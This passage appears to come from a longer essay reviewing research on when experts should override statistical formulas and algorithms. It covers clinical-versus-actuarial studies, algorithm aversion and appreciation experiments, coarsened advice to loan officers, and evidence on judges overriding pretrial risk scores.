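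An expert can also disagree with herself when she sees the same case twice. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed how much this inconsistency reduces accuracy. He had 29 clinicians judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he found the weighted sum of the 11 test scores that best reproduced her judgements, without using the true diagnoses. According to Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, this model was more accurate than the clinician on new cases in 26 of the 29 comparisons.

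A little algebra shows how a copy can beat the original. Treat each judgement as the model's prediction plus a leftover. If the leftover has nothing to do with the true diagnosis, then

judge's correlation with the truth = model's correlation with the truth × R

where R is the correlation between the judge's answers and the model's. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one.) If R is 0.8 and the model's correlation with the truth is 0.40, the judge's is only 0.32.

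The leftover may also contain real insight, such as a pattern of scores that matters only in combination. In this example, the judge would be as accurate as the model if her leftover had a correlation of just 0.13 with the truth. Most of Goldberg's clinicians were less accurate than their models, so any such insight improved their accuracy less than their inconsistency reduced it.

Dawes knew of one published study in which experts did better than models of their own judgements. Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and they were right 74% of the time, while the models were right 72% of the time. But Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling the financial ratios, many of which had highly skewed distributions, and found that 72% of the models then did better than the loan officers they were based on.

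Dawes also showed that a formula can do well without carefully chosen weights. He predicted the ratings that teachers at the University of Oregon gave 111 graduate students in psychology, using each student's admission-test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their previous college. He put the three on a common scale and added them. The total had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings. When he instead used weights estimated from half of the students and tested them on new cases, the correlation was only 0.38. For the admissions committee's own ratings, it was 0.19. The committee's figure may be unfairly low. It is based on only 23 students, and the committee had already turned away the applicants it liked least, which tends to weaken the correlation among those who remain.

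Equal weights can beat estimated ones because estimates from a small sample partly reflect chance patterns in that sample. Dawes suggests that regression needs as many as 15 or 20 cases per variable before its weights predict new cases better than equal ones. Grove and Meehl report that, in work by Dawes and Corrigan, even random weights did as well as weights copied from judges. Goldberg's models may therefore have beaten the clinicians simply by being consistent, whether or not the clinicians' weights were good.

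Experts still have to decide what the formula should measure. In a 1972 study by Einhorn that Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a regression on the features that the same doctors had recorded did. The doctors could identify the relevant features but could not combine them into a useful rating.

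### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known argument for overriding a formula. In his example, a sociologist's equation gives Professor X a 0.84 probability of going to the cinema on Friday night. If the sociologist then learns that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast, nobody would stick with 0.84. The cast is contextual information, a relevant fact that the reviewer has and the machine lacks. Formula builders leave such facts out because each one is rare, but there are many of them, and together they may affect a sizeable share of cases. A reviewer who could reliably recognise them would improve on the formula.

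Grove and Meehl doubt that experts can do this, and their reason is arithmetical. On a yes-or-no question, an expert and a formula have the same accuracy wherever they agree. If they disagree in a share d of cases, and the expert is right in a share q of those disagreements, then

expert's accuracy − formula's accuracy = d(2q − 1)

which is positive only if q is above one half. If the formula is 10 percentage points more accurate and the two disagree on a quarter of cases, the expert is right in only 30% of the disagreements.

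Grove and Meehl conclude that experts who think they have found a "broken leg", a special fact that justifies overriding the formula, tend to be wrong. The evidence does not quite establish this. In studies where expert and formula were equally accurate, the expert must have been right in about half of the cases where they disagreed. As Grove and Meehl acknowledge, many disagreements arise instead because experts weight ordinary facts badly or inconsistently, and these errors could hide a smaller number of well-judged exceptions. Discouraging those exceptions might lower accuracy further. In 1996, Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had addressed this possibility.

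Their explanation of why few facts resemble the cast is stronger. A hip cast is easy to see, and everyone knows that it usually keeps people at home. A 0.84 probability that the professor will go to the cinema is odds of 5.25 to 1, so a new fact should reverse the prediction only if it is more than 5.25 times as likely when the professor stays in as when the professor goes out. The cast easily meets that threshold. Suppose the sociologist hears instead that the professor looked tired at lunch, which is twice as common before an evening at home as before an evening out. The odds fall to about 2.6 to 1, and going to the cinema is still the better prediction, at 72%. If a recommendation has a 95% chance of being right, a new fact should reverse it only if that fact is more than 19 times as likely when the recommendation is wrong as when it is right.

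A striking detail can easily seem like stronger evidence than it is, much as the description of Dick led people to ignore the proportion of engineers. Memory makes this worse, because an expert recalls the cases where overriding the formula would have corrected a mistake and overlooks those where it would have spoiled a right answer. Grove and Meehl quote the economist Jevons: "men mark where they hit, and not where they miss". They suggest that if research shows clear-cut exceptions to be worthwhile, experts should learn to make them but set a high threshold for doing so.

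### When experience produces good intuitions

Other psychologists have studied experts whose intuitions work. Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed commanders of firefighting crews and expected to find that they chose between two options. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the commanders usually considered only one. A commander recognised a familiar pattern, thought of a plan that suited it and imagined carrying it out. If he foresaw a problem, he adjusted the plan, and he moved on to another only if he could not easily fix the first.

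In one study, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that infants were developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first they could not explain how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and identified the signs they were using. A few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Some had not appeared in the medical literature, so a formula built from the published signs would have left them out.

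Kahneman and Klein had expected to disagree about expertise, but found that their two schools judged it by different standards. Klein's school compares experts with other practitioners, often by asking their peers. Meehl's successors compare experts with a formula, and an experienced clinician can be better than a novice but still worse than the formula.

The two agreed that skilled intuition needs a regular environment, in which the available cues indicate what will happen, and long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Fires and infant infections probably give early warning signs. Share prices offer almost none, because traders would already have acted on any public information that predicted them. Feedback can also mislead. One early twentieth-century physician often sensed which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid and confirmed it by feeling their tongues, but he was spreading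 the disease himself because he did not wash his hands between patients.

Feedback alone is not enough, either. Grove and Meehl describe a 1965 study by Goldberg in which judges received immediate feedback over 861 trials and still did much worse than a formula that gave four variables equal weight. Many reviewers get less feedback than that. For example, a loan officer who rejects an applicant against the machine's advice never finds out whether that person would have repaid.

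Skill in one task may not carry over to another in the same job. Kahneman and Klein say that auditors who are good at checking accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting fraud. People also have no reliable way to tell a skilled intuition from a mistaken one, since both can feel equally certain. So a reviewer's confidence is a poor reason for an override unless her record shows that her confident overrides are usually right.

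Kahneman and Klein think formulas have a clear advantage when cues are weak, because people struggle to find such cues and use them consistently. They think formulas also have an advantage in highly predictable work, where a person's attention will occasionally lapse. But a formula needs a measurable outcome, a body of similar past cases and conditions that do not change too much, so they want people to keep monitoring its performance, which is different from reconsidering each of its answers.

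### Rules of thumb that match complex algorithms

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that people can often decide well with very little information if they use the right rule. Katsikopoulos and Canellas (2022), in *Decoding human behavior with big data?*, report a comparison of simple rules with CART, a standard machine-learning method, on 64 classification tasks. One rule, tallying, counts the reasons for and against, much as Burgess did. Another, the fast-and-frugal tree, asks a few questions in order and can give an answer after any of them. Each had an average error rate of 20.9%, against 20.4% for CART, which builds larger decision trees. CART tended to do better on easy tasks and the simple rules on hard ones.

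Gigerenzer's school explains such results by how stable the world is. A complex model can fit fine detail in past data, but the detail helps only if the future resembles the past. For example, a forecast that used only the latest official figure for flu-related doctor visits was more accurate than the far more complex Google Flu Trends. The 64 tasks do not show that rules of thumb would match current AI systems, because CART dates from 1984, the median task had only 904 cases, and Katsikopoulos and Canellas explicitly leave aside deep learning's success with images and speech.

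These results also do not vindicate the experts in Meehl's studies. A person who tallies the same reasons in every case is using a mechanical method, even if she does it in her head. In an experiment by Snook, Taylor and Bennell, volunteers looked at maps of three murders by the same killer and guessed where the killer lived. Volunteers without a rule did worse than a profiling program. Others learned that most offenders live inside a circle whose diameter joins their two crimes farthest apart, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from the program's.

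## Experiments on taking advice from an algorithm

An accurate formula improves people's decisions only if they use it. In some experiments people avoid algorithms, while in others they prefer algorithms to human advisers. Differences in what participants had seen of the algorithm and what they could choose instead explain most of this disagreement.

### Weight on advice

To measure how much someone uses numerical advice, experimenters ask for an estimate, show her the advice and let her revise. Her weight on advice is the share of the distance she moves:

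weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a participant guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 pounds and changes her answer to 152. She has moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, so her weight on advice is 0.45. The weight would be 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it fully. It is undefined if her first estimate equals the advice.

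How much weight the advice deserves depends on how accurate it is. If her errors and the adviser's are independent and average zero, the weight that minimises her mean squared error is

w = V₁ / (V₁ + V₂)

where V₁ is the variance of her own errors and V₂ the variance of the adviser's. An adviser exactly as accurate as she is deserves a weight of 0.5. Advice that averages n such people has a variance of V₁/n and deserves n/(n + 1), which is already 0.9 for nine people. In practice, according to Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, people usually move only 30–35% of the way towards advice.

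### Losing faith in an algorithm after seeing it err

The best-known evidence that people avoid algorithms comes from five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted from application data how well real business-school students had done. One group began by watching a statistical model make forecasts for 15 students and seeing the results. Another made its own forecasts and saw the results, a third saw both its own and the model's, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid according to their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

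The model's forecasts were off by 22 percentiles on average and the participants' by 27, and relying on the model would have earned participants $1.78 instead of $1.38. But people who had seen the model perform were significantly less likely to choose it than people who had not. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same when people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, a task in which people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. They were still less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four studies that allowed the comparison.

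Some of the lost confidence was reasonable. In the largest airline study, people with no experience of the task expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6 right. Those who had watched it expected about 15, which was still too optimistic but closer. Experience also halved the number of states people expected to rank correctly themselves, from about 17 to 8, when they actually got 2 right. People who had seen both the model's performance and their own still expected the model to do better.

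The participants' mistake was in how they acted on their beliefs about the model and the human. Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in both bet on the human, especially if they had seen the model perform. Among people in the same airline study who thought the model would make perfect predictions more often than they would, 63% of those who had not seen its results bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. The term "algorithm aversion" covers both this reaction to seeing a model make errors and a general preference for human advice over an algorithm's.

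### Giving an algorithm more weight than a person

Logg and colleagues found no such general preference. They gave everybody the same advice and changed only its label. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed the weight of a 164-pound man from a photograph and then saw the advice, 163 pounds, which was the average guess of 415 earlier participants. Some read that the number came from other people, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from people's estimates. Both descriptions were true. In two further experiments, people forecast the chart positions of songs and predicted how attractive and funny one stranger would find another.

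| Task | Average weight on advice labelled as human | Same advice labelled as an algorithm's |
|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Song rankings | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Romantic attraction | 0.26 | 0.38 |

Logg and colleagues call this algorithm appreciation. When 119 researchers predicted the results of the attraction experiment, they expected the opposite. On average, they predicted that people would give the human advice 14 percentage points more weight.

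People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's (algorithm appreciation) and still give it too little (automation neglect). In another experiment, the human advice came from one randomly chosen participant and the algorithm's came from the estimates of 314. People gave the human advice an average weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. By the formula above, the weights should have been about 0.5 for the human advice and almost 1 for the algorithm's, so people undervalued the algorithm's advice by much more, even though they preferred it.

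The two research teams' results are consistent, given what participants had seen. Participants in Logg's experiments did not know how the algorithm had performed. Dietvorst's control groups did not know either, and they preferred the model or were indifferent.

People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on whose judgement is the alternative. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task and asked people, before they had seen any results, whose estimate should determine their pay. 88% chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, but only 66% chose it over their own. Attachment to one's own judgement cannot fully explain algorithm aversion, however, because in one of the 2015 studies, people who had seen the model err also became more willing to bet on a stranger's forecasts over the model's.

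A reviewer always has her own judgement as an alternative to the machine's. If she learns how cases turn out, she will also see the machine make mistakes, as Dietvorst's participants did. If outcomes take years to appear, or never do, her experience is closer to that of Logg's participants, who did not see the algorithm make mistakes.

Professional experience may make people less willing to take advice of any kind. Logg and colleagues gave four questions to 70 people who worked in American national security and to 301 members of the public. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it came from people or an algorithm, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when it came from an algorithm. But the accuracy result is based on only three events, and the advice for one of them was badly wrong, with a 12% probability for an event that happened.

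### Letting people adjust the forecast

If people reject an algorithm because they cannot stop its mistakes, giving them some control might make them more willing to use it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* by asking people to predict American high-school students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test. They told participants that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and let them choose between the model's forecasts and their own.

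In the first study, with 288 people, 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and nearly as many, 73%, did when they could change 10 of the 20 forecasts as much as they liked. In a second study, with 816 people, 47% chose a model they could not adjust, 71% chose one they could adjust by up to either 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68% chose one they could adjust by up to 2. People allowed to adjust by up to 2 percentiles changed the forecasts by 1.3 on average.

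People who could adjust the model made more accurate forecasts, because fewer of them abandoned it. Someone who can move a forecast by at most 2 percentiles can't make it worse by more than that, but also can't remove more than 2 points of a 17-point error. An organisation that sets such a limit gains the model's accuracy by making people comfortable using it, but gives up most of the corrections it might have wanted from them.

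### A human in the loop who lowered accuracy

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, used a similar task to measure people's willingness to use an algorithm and how they changed its recommendations. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted the test ranks of 20 American students from nine facts about each. Before each block of five students, participants chose whether to take recommendations from a statistical model or from another person. The experimenters told participants that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and selected recommendations so that the two sources never differed by more than 2 percentiles.

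In the delegation group, the recommendation became the participant's answer, while participants in the human-in-the-loop group could change it freely. In 40% of cases, the experimenters gave this second group a recommendation from the source they had not chosen, to separate the effect of the source from the effect of choosing it. Nobody learned the results during the task.

Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time when choosing it meant delegating to it entirely, and about 73% of the time when they could adjust its recommendations. But the average error rose from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles, a small but statistically significant increase of about 3%.

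Participants changed 63% of the recommendations, so they were not simply approving them. They changed the algorithm's recommendations as often as the other person's, but by slightly less. Sele and Chugunova counted the least accurate quarter of recommendations, those at least 26 percentiles from the truth, as large errors. Participants changed these slightly less often than the rest (60% against 64%), and their changes were smaller (an average of 9.6 percentiles against 11.3).

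The task gave reviewers little chance to succeed, though the result looks like a serious failure of oversight. They saw the same nine facts as the model and had no contextual information, so they could not tell when a student's score was far from what those facts suggested. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people will make many changes without a sound basis, but weaker evidence about reviewers who have information the model lacks.

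Adjustments reduced accuracy here, although the freedom to adjust had improved it in Dietvorst's studies, because the comparisons were different. Dietvorst's participants could reject the model and rely on their own worse forecasts, while the people in Sele and Chugunova's delegation group had to accept a recommendation. The extra uptake of the algorithm in Zurich also could not improve accuracy, because the alternative source was equally good.

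A rough calculation shows how the two effects combine. Suppose the model's error is 17.4 percentiles, an adjusted forecast's is 18.0 and an unaided person's is 22. The first two figures are from Zurich and the third is invented. With the uptake in Dietvorst's first study,

no adjustment allowed: 0.32 × 17.4 + 0.68 × 22 = 20.5

adjustment allowed: 0.76 × 18.0 + 0.24 × 22 = 19.0

Letting staff adjust the model's output is better if they are free to ignore the model. If the organisation can require them to use it, or can automate the decision, the error falls to 17.4.

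### Identical grades with different labels

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested whether professionals would correct a mistake when they could see the evidence. Each of 1,339 Greek schoolteachers saw a student's exercise, a list marking each of its five answers as correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Teachers were randomly told that the grade came from either a colleague or an AI system. The proposed grade was either too harsh, with four answers correct and a fair grade of 8, or too lenient, with one answer correct and a fair grade of 2. Each teacher then gave their own grade.

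A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points from the fair grade in either version. The average distances were:

| Proposed grade | Labelled as a colleague's | Labelled as an AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

For harsh grades, the raw difference between the labels is 0.20 points, or about 14%. The paper's headline figure of 22% comes from a regression that adjusts for teachers' characteristics, subjects and counties. The adjusted difference is 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). For lenient grades, the label made no statistically significant difference.

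The label had less influence than the proposed grade. Even when teachers thought a colleague had made the mistake, they left an average error of 1.4 to 1.9 points, which they could have removed by counting the correct answers. Anchoring is a likely reason, since they saw the proposed 5 before giving their own grade. It would also explain the contrast with the national security professionals, who made their own estimates first and discounted the advice, although the two experiments differ in many other ways.

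Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the harsh-grade effect to teachers' belief that the AI was more competent. This explanation is doubtful, because the paper also reports that teachers rated human graders as more able in both versions. The experimenters asked about competence only after the teachers had graded, so some answers may have been justifications for those grades. The main result does not depend on this explanation, because each teacher saw a randomly assigned label.

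### Changing the advice

Designers can change a machine's advice, for instance by making it less detailed, instead of trying to change how people treat it. A lender might have three equally common kinds of loan applicant, whose chances of repaying are 55%, 75% and 95%, and a machine that estimates these chances correctly. If the lender considers approving someone who defaults as bad as rejecting someone who would repay, it should approve all three kinds. A loan officer who gives the machine too little weight approves only applicants who score at least 70%, so she rejects those with a 55% chance.

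Now suppose the machine tells her only that an applicant's score is above 50%. If she treats this as a score of 75%, the average in that range, she approves all three kinds of applicant, and her share of correct decisions rises from 71.7% to 75%. Having less information could never improve an ideal reasoner's decisions, but it improves hers because she can no longer single out the applicants she would wrongly reject.

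Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, turn this idea into a general method. They assume that the reviewer updates in the right direction, but not as a Bayesian would. They prove that if the designer knows what she has already concluded about a case, some two-way split of the machine's scores does better than showing her the exact score. Designers rarely know this, and the paper shows that without that knowledge, the best two-way split is approximately at the score where someone relying only on the machine would switch from rejecting to approving.

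They tested the method on 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors, who earned 10 cents for each correct decision on simplified versions of real applications. Some saw no machine output, and some saw the exact score. The others learned only whether the score was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%. The theory implies a 50% threshold here, because both kinds of correct decision paid the same. Participants with the 50% threshold were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw exact scores and 6 points more accurate than those who saw no machine output. They also decided about 7% faster than those who saw exact scores.

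The specialists' own reading of an application added nothing to the machine's score as a predictor of repayment, so a perfect Bayesian would have followed the machine every time. According to Dreyfuss and Hoong, the 4-point gain closed 40% of the gap between specialists with exact scores and that ideal. Specialists given coarser scores therefore still did about 6 points worse than the machine alone. In this task, coarser advice helped only by reducing the harm reviewers did. Where reviewers do have contextual information, hiding the exact score could make it harder for them to combine the two. A fact-checking study by Agarwal and colleagues, which the paper cites, found no benefit from coarser signals.

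Designers can also allow for partial adherence, meaning that people will follow only some of the advice. In the loan example, a more stubborn officer might approve only if the score is at least 80%. The message "above 50%" would then backfire, because its average of 75% would not persuade her to approve anybody. A higher threshold gives her a message strong enough to act on:

| Score the officer requires | Correct decisions with exact scores | With "above 50%" | With "above 70%" |
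|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 71.7% | 75.0% | 71.7% |
| 80% | 55.0% | 25.0% | 71.7% |

The right threshold therefore depends on the person. Using specialists' past decisions, Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that about 45% of the specialists would do better with a threshold other than 50%, and that personal thresholds would raise average accuracy by another 2.5 points. These are predictions from a statistical model, and they have not yet tested it by giving people the thresholds it recommends.

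Partial adherence matters even more when a plan has several steps. Suppose a machine can recommend a standard treatment that gives 60 units of benefit, or an intensive one that gives 100 if the doctor completes it but only 20 if she stops halfway. If doctors always completed the intensive treatment, it would be the better recommendation. If they complete it only 40% of the time, its expected benefit is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 20 = 52, and the standard treatment is better. The intensive treatment is better only when doctors complete it more than half the time, so the designer has to measure how often they do and update the advice as that rate changes.

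## Judges and child-welfare screeners who can override a risk score

Participants in most of these experiments had only a few cents or points at stake. Judges and child-welfare officials who review machine recommendations can keep a person in jail or send an investigator to a family's home. They often know the context of a case, so their overrides have a better chance of being right than those of students guessing test ranks.

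### What a bail score predicts

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether and on what terms to release the defendant before trial. She may release him on his promise to return, set money bail that he must pay first, or detain him. Setting money bail often amounts to detention. In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) describes a man in Kentucky who could not pay $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. The judge has to weigh such harm against the risk of pretrial misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested again.

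A risk score estimates that risk, usually by adding up points for facts such as the defendant's age, earlier convictions and missed court dates. To turn the score into a recommendation, somebody has to decide how much risk is too much by choosing a cut-off and attaching advice to the scores on each side of it.

An influential 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reports that the study found letting the algorithm decide could reduce jail populations by 42% with no change in crime. But few courts let an algorithm decide. Most give the score to a judge, who can ignore it, so they also need to know whether judges' overrides help.

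### Outcomes that nobody observes

If a judge detains a defendant the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have committed misconduct if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decisions determine which outcomes appear in the data.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 10 of them commit misconduct, a rate of 12.5%. If she had released all 100, the total could have been anywhere from 10 to 30. It would have been 10 if her detentions prevented no misconduct and 30 if all 20 people she detained would have committed it.

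Courts often assign judges to cases by a rota, which helps to narrow the range. Judges who work similar shifts see a similar mix of defendants, almost as if the court had drawn lots, so economists call the assignment quasi-random. Suppose a more lenient judge in the same court releases 90% of her defendants and 13% of those commit misconduct. Extending the line through the two judges' rates to a release rate of 100% gives 13.5%. On that estimate, only 3 or 4 of the first judge's 20 detainees would have committed misconduct. With dozens of judges, some of whom release nearly everybody, the line does not have to extend far. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used quasi-random assignment in this way to estimate misconduct risk by race in New York City. They attributed two thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to the disparate impact of release decisions.

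### A city where most judges did worse than the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) applied the method to overrides in 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges received a report with scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. The algorithm recommended detention for the 16% of defendants with the highest new-arrest score. Judges overrode 54% of these recommendations and 12% of the recommendations to release, or 18% of all recommendations.

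Judges differ in strictness as well as in how well they predict misconduct, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who overrides the algorithm only because she is stricter than its designers will detain the defendants with the next-highest scores, and her misconduct rate will match the algorithm's. Her rate can differ only if she ranks defendants differently.

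Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' decisions raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. The version in the *Review of Economic Studies* reports the same 90–10 split.

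The last result is surprising. The court released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. The study estimates that the rate would have been 14.7% if the court had released everybody. By a rough calculation, these figures imply that the people whom judges detained had a misconduct risk of only about 9%, well below that of the people they released. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one point, which translates to about six points for the detainees' risk, so their true risk could have been as high as that of the people released. The share of judges who did worse than chance is also uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points, compared with 6 for the share who did worse than the algorithm.

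Angelova and colleagues point out that releasing everybody would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants. But on the same figures, the number of defendants who commit misconduct would have risen from about 13.2 to 14.7 for every 100 arrested, because more of them would have been free.

Most judges still did worse than the algorithm when the researchers changed the method. In one version, they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone else, and at least 87% of judges did worse. Without using the quasi-random assignment, they could say only that the share of judges who did worse was between 0% and 98%. The city's algorithm was a simple points system, and 95% of the judges did worse than a more sophisticated machine-learning model.

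### What the better judges did differently

The differences between judges persisted over time, which suggests they were not just luck. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Judges whose earlier record predicted a misconduct rate one point above the algorithm's were, on average, 0.69 points above it in the later half.

To find out what the better judges did, the researchers divided the 62 into two groups. They used a generous standard, counting a judge as high-skill if the estimated probability that she did worse than the algorithm was below 90%. Misconduct was 1.5 points lower than under the algorithm in the high-skill group and 3.5 points higher in the low-skill group. Since the overall average was 2.4 points higher, the high-skill judges must have handled about 22% of the cases. The group is therefore broader than the best tenth, and it probably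 includes some judges who did slightly worse than the algorithm.

High-skill judges overrode the algorithm about as often as other judges, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on the facts the algorithm used. Years of experience, political affiliation and having a law degree did not predict which group a judge was in. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but this may be a coincidence, because it was the only statistically significant result among several characteristics, and only barely so.

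The groups seem to have differed in how they used contextual information. Angelova and colleagues modelled each group's decisions from the facts available to the algorithm, much as Goldberg had modelled his clinicians. The low-skill judges did worse than the model of their own decisions, as most of the clinicians had, whereas the high-skill judges did better than theirs, so whatever they added to the recorded facts was useful.

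The risk reports include details that the algorithm ignores, such as whether the defendant has a telephone, and high-skill and low-skill judges used these details differently. Low-skill judges were less willing than high-skill judges to release people with no telephone number or with an address in another state, though neither fact predicts misconduct well. Low-skill judges were also more willing to release people whose reports noted aggravating factors, which do predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the high-skill judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less on demographic facts such as race.

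High-skill judges were also 9.9 points less likely to set money bail, and more likely to order drug or alcohol conditions, supervision or no contact with the victim. Angelova and colleagues treat this as another sign that these judges understood the defendants better. If supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, these judges may have succeeded partly by choosing better whom to release and partly by improving the behaviour of the people they released, which an algorithm that recommends only release or detention cannot do.

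This study is some of the best evidence that the "broken leg" exceptions Meehl described exist and that some people can recognise them, but it is also evidence that most people with the authority to make such exceptions cannot recognise them. To keep only the useful overrides, a court would have to identify the judges who make them, and the study's estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise for that.

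### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to contradict this. For each first court hearing, the researchers randomly decided whether the judge would see the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history, and its recommendation. The judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 of these cases, about 40% of the trial. They present the results to illustrate their statistical method, not as the trial's final findings.

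Randomisation solves part of the selective labels problem without extrapolation. Suppose that 75 of every 100 defendants in each group would stay out of trouble if released on a signature bond. Nobody knows that number, but it is about the same in both groups because defendants were assigned at random. If judges with the score release 60 of these people and judges without it release 57, the score has prevented three unnecessary bail decisions per 100 defendants. Researchers can calculate this from the observed difference between the groups, without knowing how many would have stayed out of trouble.

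Seeing the recommendation made judges agree with it 5.6 percentage points more often, but they still went against it in more than a quarter of cases. Their decisions were no more accurate, whether Ben-Michael and colleagues counted unnecessary bail, new arrests after release, or both. The researchers also found no evidence that judges were picking the right recommendations to override.

The trial had no group in which the score decided alone, but researchers know what it would have recommended in each case and could calculate the best and worst results consistent with the data. The score would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judges did, with no clear reduction in new arrests. The judges were clearly better if an unnecessary bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested. Below that ratio, neither was clearly better. An open-source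 language model, Llama 3, was also harsher than the judges when given the same facts as the score, but it is much weaker than current models.

So an algorithm would have done better than most judges in one place, and probably worse than the judges in another. One likely reason is that the two studies used different cut-offs. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm's cut-off until it released as many people as the judge did. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the score at the cut-off that came with it, which was harsher than the judges' decisions. An invented example shows how much the cut-off can matter. Of 100 defendants, 25 would be arrested again if released on a signature bond.

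| Who decides | Given cash bail | Bail unnecessary | Released, then arrested | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 20 | 13 | 18 | 31 |
| Score at its own cut-off | 40 | 24 | 9 | 33 |
| Score at the judge's rate | 20 | 10 | 15 | 25 |

The score ranks defendants better than the judge does, but its designers have set the cut-off too low, so its recommendations are wrong more often than her decisions. A study would favour the judge if it compared the first two rows, but the score if it compared the first and third. The same may be true in Dane County, though the trial's published comparisons cannot confirm it.

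The studies also used different scores and examined different decisions, cash bail in one and release in the other. The judges in Wisconsin may have been more like the best tenth of judges in the mid-Atlantic city. In both studies, giving judges a score they could override did not achieve what its supporters hoped. In Wisconsin the judges' accuracy did not change, and in the mid-Atlantic city most judges would have done better by following the algorithm's ranking.

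### Recommendations that take the blame

Judges may also follow or override a recommendation because of how a mistake would affect them. Newspapers may name a judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime, but if she detains someone who would have caused no trouble, nobody can show that she was wrong.

Albright describes the choice with a simple model. Let p be the probability of misconduct if the judge does not require money, and M the blame she expects if it happens. Let q be the probability that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and D what his detention costs her. She sets money bail if

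p × M > q × D

If q × D is 1 and M is 10, the judge sets money bail for anyone whose risk is above 10%. If a recommendation to be lenient shifts half the blame to whoever wrote it, M falls to 5 and her threshold rises to 20%. She releases more people even though her opinion of each defendant has not changed.

A change in Kentucky law made it possible to test whether recommendations affect judges only by informing them. Pretrial officers there used a 12-question checklist to score each defendant from 0 to 24 points, and could tell the judge by telephone whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law recommended no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, meaning 13 points or fewer. The checklist stayed the same. If recommendations work only by informing judges, this one should have had little effect, because judges could already hear the risk level.

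Before the law, about 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants avoided money bail. Afterwards, the share rose by roughly 15 percentage points compared with high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had apparently been ignoring, so part of this rise might still be due to that information.

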